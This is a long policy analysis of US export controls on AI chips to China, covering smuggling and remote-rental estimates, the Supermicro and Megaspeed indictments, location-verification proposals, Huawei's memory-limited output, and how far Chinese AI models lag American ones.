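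The starting figure of 31 is less realistic because it assumes no smuggling. IFP treats 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as typical, which lowers the advantage to between 11 and 12 before Washington approves any sales. From that starting point, B30A sales would still cut the American advantage sharply, to about a third of its initial level rather than an eighth.

The estimates also count only chips obtained in one year. IFP put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputers at about five times in 2025. A country that gets 31 times as many new chips as its rival will extend that lead quickly, but its total computing power will not be 31 times as large for some years. The estimates do not include computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

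### A limit that rises with the frontier

Another approach is to let China buy chips that stay a fixed distance behind the best ones, as American policy did before 2022. The H200 decision came close to this, because the chip was one generation behind Blackwell. IFP reports that in October 2025 a White House adviser described the aim as selling less advanced chips in quantities that would preserve the American lead.

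The strongest evidence that the limit should rise over time is how quickly a fixed one comes to cover ordinary products. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia released in October 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285. When BIS set the TPP limit at 4,800 a year later, controls meant for AI data centres also covered this card. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China, the 4090D.

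IFP's method also suggests that the H200 policy would have reduced the American advantage less than B30A exports would have. A million H200s have the processing power of about 264,000 B300s. If China had received them all and smuggled in nothing, the American advantage would have fallen from 31 times to about 12 times, roughly the same effect as IFP expects from smuggling. With both the H200 exports and smuggling, it would have been about 7 times.

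That result depends more on the limit on quantity than on the age of the chip. If a two-year-old chip offers half as much processing power per dollar, a buyer who can get unlimited numbers of them can catch up by spending twice as much, plus the extra cost of power and networking. A performance limit that rises over time therefore needs a limit on quantity as well, which the computer controls of the 1990s lacked.

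Officials also have to raise the limit, and for the right reasons. When they raised the limit on computers in 2002, they relied on an industry forecast. The January 2026 rule has no schedule for increases. By March 2026, Nvidia was already moving factory capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so if the rule doesn't change, it will soon hold China two generations behind.

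### Selling enough to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and long-time chief executive, argues that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep it from building a rival industry. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia profits from the sales, but his argument could still be right. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and would have to adapt and retest them to use another company's chips. If they can buy Nvidia chips, they have little reason to do that work, and Huawei loses revenue and the users who would find the faults in its software.

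IFP replies that Huawei's problem is supply. It cites estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips work when they leave the factory, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's Blackwells. China also made almost no high-bandwidth memory in 2025. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, American imports take no sales from it. IFP adds that the Chinese government can create demand for Huawei's chips whenever it wants, for instance by keeping American chips out of important infrastructure.

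The events of 2026 support the second half of this reply. Washington offered the H200, and Beijing kept most of the chips out even though Chinese companies wanted them. But IFP had also predicted that such restrictions would be short-lived or shrink, because China could not meet its own needs, and a year later they were still in place. The B30A might have tempted Beijing more, since it would have had almost twice the H200's processing power.

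Beijing's decision to block the H200 is also some of the best evidence for Huang's view of how dependence works. If Huawei would sell out anyway, the block gains it few sales this year. It makes more sense if officials want to guarantee Huawei's future orders and get developers used to its software before its production grows. They may instead have been bargaining for better chips, but if they were protecting Huawei, they agree with Huang that American chips would hold it back. The block also makes Huang's policy hard to carry out, because the United States cannot keep China dependent on chips that Beijing will not let in.

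The choice between these approaches depends partly on timing. If the next few years of AI development matter most, a large lead in computing power now is worth a stronger Huawei later. If China can soon make good chips in quantity, the lead will be brief and the lost market may be permanent. IFP proposes withholding the chips and also tightening the controls on chipmaking equipment to slow the growth of China's own production. The tighter equipment controls would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

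### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act, a bill led by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would make some of these decisions harder for a president to reverse. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 is less powerful than Blackwell, so its sales could continue if Congress did not object.

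In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill. The Overwatch Act got further. Banks had it added to the Senate's version of the defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the negotiators the last approval they needed. The Business Times reported that, as of 9 December 2026, the act was in the House's final version of the defence bill alongside the MATCH Act but was not yet law.

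## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Smugglers brought restricted chips into China, and data centres abroad rented others to Chinese companies over the internet without a licence. Smuggling was always illegal under US law, but renting was generally legal until November 2026.

### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips, about a third of the country's total. The group was 90 percent confident that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have given China more AI computing power than the chips it had bought legally or made.

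Epoch AI counted the chips in two places: where they left the legal supply chain, and where they went on sale in China. For the diversion count, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025. They involved about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. The smallest was a student with six chips. Epoch AI then adjusted the total in two ways:

*smuggled total = alleged total × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detected*

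Nobody has measured the share detected. Epoch AI drew partly on estimates for tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. It settled on a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, although one of its notes gives the upper end as 60. A simplified example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that the known cases really brought in 150,000 H100s' worth of chips:

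| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100s |
|---|---|
| 80% | 188,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion count gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about detection accounts for most of the uncertainty.

A single detection rate may also be misleading, because a scheme worth billions of dollars is probably harder to hide than one worth a few million. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. If investigators have already found most of the very large schemes, the true total is near the bottom of the range, but one undiscovered scheme of that size would raise it considerably.

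The resale count was possible because selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which it put between about 200 and 12,000. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI assumed that such dealers handled about 82 percent of smuggled chips, which would bring the total in this example to 146,000. Its simulation of the resale count gave a median estimate of smuggled chips equivalent to 700,000 H100s through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

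The same evidence shows that smuggled chips cost more. One dealer charged $230 million for servers that the manufacturer priced at $180 million, and another charged more than $103 million for $50 million worth. A company that pays double gets half as many chips for the same money, so the controls reduced how many chips some buyers could afford even when they failed to keep the chips out.

### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade figures

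Epoch AI compared its results with two earlier estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria produced the other for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets, they compare as follows:

| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
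| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in total computing power than in the number of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI counted about a quarter more chips than CNAS but over 50 percent more computing power, because it thought smugglers had carried more H100s and fewer of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumed about half the chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its resale count on the CNAS approach, so the rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

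Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, because a smuggler has to hide the shipment from the exporting country but has little reason to hide it from China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s.

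However, trade figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons. Customs offices may classify the same goods differently, or one may record where the goods were made and the other where they were last shipped from. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. These shipments may overlap with known cases, so adding them to the other estimates could count some of them twice.

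*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is enough for about 1.1 million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Blackwell chips do more work with the same power, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher. That would put it near the top of Epoch AI's range, but the SemiAnalysis estimate may also include chips smuggled during 2026.

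### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing advanced AI technology to China (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The defendants are the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun.

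Prosecutors allege that a company outside China ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers and that brokers sent most of them on. They say $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse the group of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector.

Supermicro suspended the people charged. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

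Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI used the difference of 50,000 as its figure for alleged diversion, but allowed that none of those chips might have gone to China.

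On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected the two cases. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, worked with Liaw and Chang and used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. Prosecutors say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. The Business Times reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

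The new indictment could affect Epoch AI's estimate, which treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in the Supermicro servers, Epoch AI counted them twice. If all of them were, the alleged total would fall from the equivalent of 282,000 H100s to about 171,000. But earlier reports named other suppliers for Megaspeed, so the orders in the indictment may be additional.

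Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of involvement. The company told reporters in March that strict compliance was a priority. Jensen Huang told the Senate that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened with Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Huang also admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The hearing increased support in Congress for stricter controls.

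Smuggling takes other routes besides large server orders. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted chips also reached China through purchases by universities.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese AI company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its program and data over the internet, and get back a trained model while the chips stay in Malaysia. Export controls applied mainly to moving goods, so renting generally needed no licence unless the customer was on a sanctions list or the work fell under an end-use control. The US government now disputes part of this. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

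The United States has more influence over rented chips than smuggled ones, because rented chips stay with a company that wants to keep buying American products. Washington can press that company to cut off a customer, but it has no such influence over a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. Cutting off a customer prevents later work, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

The scale of renting is even less certain than the scale of smuggling. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated in November that smuggled and rented chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s from legal purchases and its own factories. If "almost half" means 45 to 48 percent, the smuggled and rented chips would be equivalent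 to 1.06 to 1.2 million H100s. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 for smuggled chips leaves 400,000 to 540,000 rented.

This sum combines estimates made for different dates, so it is only approximate. Megaspeed's records suggest that it is plausible. If the 86,000 chips at its sites were as powerful on average as the missing ones, they had the computing power of about 190,000 H100s. Megaspeed alone could then have supplied more than a third of the rented total.

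*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese AI model, had drawn attention to the practice.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Three months later BIS restricted it. Chip supplies to a data centre anywhere in the world now need a licence if the data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The limit is also equivalent to about 200 of Nvidia's more powerful B300s, which would fill fewer than three of its 72-chip racks. Megaspeed's 86,000 chips would exceed the limit more than a hundredfold.

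The rule counts linked data centres together, so buyers cannot get round it by clustering, as they could in 2000. But it counts unconnected data centres separately, so a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, if those operators had no other large Chinese customers. The company would struggle to train one model on all 7,000 chips, because they could not exchange data quickly enough. However, each group of 700 could run its own copy of a finished model for different users.

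The rule should therefore restrict training more than everyday use, which fits its stated aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models (rule text quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil favours American companies, because it exempts buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. An American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption does not let American companies rent to Chinese customers above the 12 million limit.

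Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This gives Washington a way to punish a foreign operator without seizing its chips, since almost any operator of a large data centre will want newer ones. The threat will work less well on an operator that plans to leave the business or can buy what it needs from China.

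### First effects on Southeast Asian data centres

Within about two weeks, Nanos and colleagues wrote that suppliers and investors were "putting the brakes on anything related to China". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of their analysis, values the delayed or cancelled AI cloud business at $12.58 billion. It adds that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused related loans.

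Malaysia has a lot to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, but investors and lenders were reassessing the risk, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power. She expects those companies and the data centres' financiers to lose out.

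These are reactions to uncertainty as much as to the rule itself. BIS had not had time to decide many licence applications, and a company that delays an order may still place it in 2027. The ongoing Megaspeed scandal also gave Nvidia and its bankers another reason for caution. Still, when shipments to a whole country stop, customers with no Chinese connection have to wait too, so the rule has already interrupted some permitted use.

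AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies to train more of their models at home and run them abroad. That shift would fit the limit, which allows small groups of chips at separate sites. It would also make chips inside China more valuable and so increase the reward for smuggling them.

### How to find a chip by timing its replies

In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of IFP says BIS currently has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. Location verification would give it one. The best-known method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

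A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The landmark checks the signature and measures the delay:

*greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2*

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between a landmark in Singapore and a chip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

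A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore describes this method as harder to fake than GPS, although much less precise. A fast answer proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it has been moved, because network congestion can also delay the answer. The method also works poorly near borders, since it cannot easily distinguish a chip in southern China from one in northern Vietnam.

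A smuggler could keep the chip offline so that it never responds. Regulators would then know something was wrong, but not where the chip was or whether it was just broken or in storage. The system's security also depends on the hardware that protects the secret key, because someone who extracted the key could respond from a cheap device in Malaysia while the chip ran in China.

Location also does not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Chips that Megaspeed lawfully rented to Alibaba would have passed every location check. An IAEA inspector who measures uranium learns what a plant has produced, but location verification does not show what a chip is computing. BIS would still need records of a data centre's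 customers to enforce the November rule.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, compared this method with GPS-style location, stock records and inspections by video or mail. It found that the most robust approach was a central system of timed messages, with inspectors visiting suspicious sites. Such a system would help investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. But the study warned of significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. It recommended making one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a chip that answered from Singapore was supposed to be there.

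### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. As of 9 December 2026 it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, and was not yet law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Under that text, the Commerce Department would have to:

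- require a security mechanism on advanced chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, within one year
- make companies report, under a rule also due within one year, when the mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, or shows signs of tampering
- assess stronger mechanisms within two years, after which it could require them within two more.

The department could choose the mechanism, which could be timed messages, physical inspections or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), statements from the companies.

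The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Other work also suggests that at least a basic system is feasible. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out several methods that governments could introduce in about a year. CSET advises letting companies try different approaches before BIS settles on one.

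Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks the bill is too weak and too slow. The May 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require basic mechanisms, half the time allowed in the March text, but stronger mechanisms might now be four years away. The bill also refers to "periodic" inspections, which would let a smuggler prepare for a visit. Rehman wants random inspections, and wants the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which the bill permits but does not require.

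The objection to announced inspections is strong, because prosecutors say the people in the Supermicro case deceived an inspector with fake equipment. A timed message would have been harder to fool, since an empty server has no secret key to answer with. An option based on company statements would be the easiest to abuse, because a dishonest company could lie. Whichever option the department chooses, it will also need staff to follow up the alerts, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. The requirement would also do nothing about chips already in China.

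## What the controls have done to China's computing power and AI models

Chinese companies smuggle and rent American chips because China cannot make enough good ones. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

In their full study, which Epoch AI published, they expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in chip numbers, because Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has only about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's projected output comes to the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia.

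In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs on computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But in September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

### Why memory limits Huawei's output

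An AI chip combines a processor with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. Without fast memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia buys its HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. In December 2024 the US government restricted HBM exports to China, including exports of Korean memory. Chinese factories can still make more processors, but Huawei cannot turn them into good AI chips unless it can get HBM.

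Chinese firms stocked up before the rule took effect, buying about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks. Epoch AI also assumes that a fifth of chips fail during packaging, so each working 910C uses up ten stacks. Huawei's stock then ran down as follows:

- 610,000 910Cs used 6.1 million stacks.
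- 300,000 older 910Bs, with four stacks each, used 1.5 million.
- The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026.

Memory smuggled in 2025 would allow another 150,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2026 breaks down by type of memory:

| Chip | Number | Memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
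| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM, smuggled | 40,000 |

Foreign memory therefore supports more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. Epoch AI's smuggling figures are speculative, based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung's memory.

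The 950PR is fairly direct evidence of an HBM shortage. It is newer than the 910C but reads its memory at half the speed, probably because Huawei could not get enough HBM. Huawei markets it for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than writing the answers. The controls are only part of the reason HBM is scarce. Even Nvidia is considering putting less memory in a future chip because of high prices and short supply.

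CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its HBM production quickly. To see how much this would help, Epoch AI compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM:

*gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory*

For 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. For 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 100. The memory shortage eases, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, partly because Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied it in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. These forecasts depend on how fast CXMT grows. But on Epoch AI's figures, even an 18-fold increase in Chinese HBM production between 2026 and 2030 would leave Huawei making less than a fifth of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

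### All the computing power China can use

Huawei's output is only part of what Chinese companies have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written soon after the Supermicro charges of March 2026, adds up every source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
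| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated how much computing power China's models would need for training and use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The rented share is the least certain part of the total, and is about twice what Grunewald's estimate of smuggled and rented chips implied.

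A reader of the article pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials were counting 16-bit operations, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China. If they were counting 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000.

Without the controls, China would get 6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 if it still took 26 percent of Nvidia's output, its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 rule. That is almost seven times what Huawei will make and more than twice ChinaTalk's total for all sources and years. The estimate is rough, because the Chinese government might have limited imports to protect Huawei, as it did with the H200. But the gap is so large that the controls very probably kept China from getting most of the computing power it would otherwise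 have bought. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than Chinese factories could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

### From a compute gap to years of delay

The largest AI models require many chips at one site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs to study one of China's biggest sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. This gave an estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. The world's largest site,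 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power.

A simple formula converts such a ratio into time:

*lag in years = ln(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ ln(leader's yearly growth factor)*

The result is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. For Horinger and Colossus 2 this gives:

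*ln(14) ÷ ln(3.3) = 2.2 years*

Epoch AI's list of past record holders confirms the figure. The largest site in August 2024 was a Google data centre with 80,000 H100-equivalents, which reached that size 27 months before Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate for Horinger. Because Horinger's chips are uncertain, the gap could be roughly 1.7 to 2.9 years.

How many years Huawei is behind Nvidia depends as much on the growth rate of Nvidia's output as on the ratio between the two companies' output. Nvidia's output is 26 times Huawei's. Huawei is 2.7 years behind if Nvidia's output has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and 4.7 years behind if it has only been doubling each year, as Epoch AI expects it to do until 2028.

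The formula does not predict how long the follower will take to catch up, which depends on how fast the follower grows. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028. If the world record keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will be about three years behind by then. The formula also ignores the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers rent abroad and the software that makes Huawei's chips slower in practice than their specifications suggest. Above all, it measures only hardware, and a developer with less hardware may still produce a good model.

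### How far behind the models are

Chinese developers lag much less in models than in hardware. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which companies run themselves and sell access to. For each open model, he found the date when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmark tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

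The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards. Moonshot had already started selling access to the model on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and the lag is 52 days if counted from then. But Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

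Other tests show larger gaps. Epoch AI measures capabilities with its own index, and its *Open-weight models* collects its research on the subject, including an October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka's index, December 2026 | 3 months |
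| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates its score. Private questions prevent this, so the gap of eight to ten months is probably more accurate for unfamiliar tasks than the smaller gap on well-known benchmarks. Even ten months is less than half the lag in the largest data centres.

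A model that lags behind can still be dangerous. In another experiment that Epoch AI lists, GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases.

Nobody knows how large the model gap would be without the controls. With several times as much computing power, Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead, so a small model gap does not show that the controls had no effect. But a small model gap still needs explaining, because the hardware gap is large.

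### Can efficiency explain it?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, but a follower only three months behind gains little from this. Suppose the computing power needed for a given score falls tenfold every year, which is very fast. After three months, a follower would still need a little over half as much as the leader did. Making up a 14-fold disadvantage would take more than a year of such progress. Chinese developers must therefore be more efficient than their American rivals, or have some other advantage.

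Some Chinese models probably are more efficient than American ones. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, a shortage of chips may have pushed Z.AI to find efficiency gains that American companies had less need to look for. But American companies can copy a published method and apply it on many more chips.

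The most famous case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported training its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The figure of 2,048 chips leaves out the experiments before the final training run. DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 until October 2023, and the chip matched the H100 in processing power. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that the 2022 limits let too much through, though many people concluded from it that the chip controls had failed.

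DeepSeek did much worse without Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis also reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was.

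Huawei's chips may have improved since then. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, DeepSeek's trouble with R2 may reflect Huawei's software in 2025 more than what Chinese chips can do now.

### Foreign chips and old stock

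Comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's exaggerates China's disadvantage in AI models, because Chinese developers train mostly on foreign chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent had been trained on Western hardware.

According to ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and rented chips made up about half of China's computing power, and legal imports another sixth. The rest of the world had about six times as much computing power as China, a much smaller ratio than Nvidia's 26-to-1 lead over Huawei in yearly output. If the world's computing power grew as fast as the record for the largest data centre, a ratio of six would put China about 18 months behind. That is much closer to Chinese models' lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks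 than the lag that a 26-to-1 ratio would imply.

Delays in sending data between countries matter little for large training runs on chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, because the chips mainly exchange data inside the data centre. A reader made this point in response to ChinaTalk, which doubts that developers can use the chips for such runs because of the delay. Chinese rules against sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

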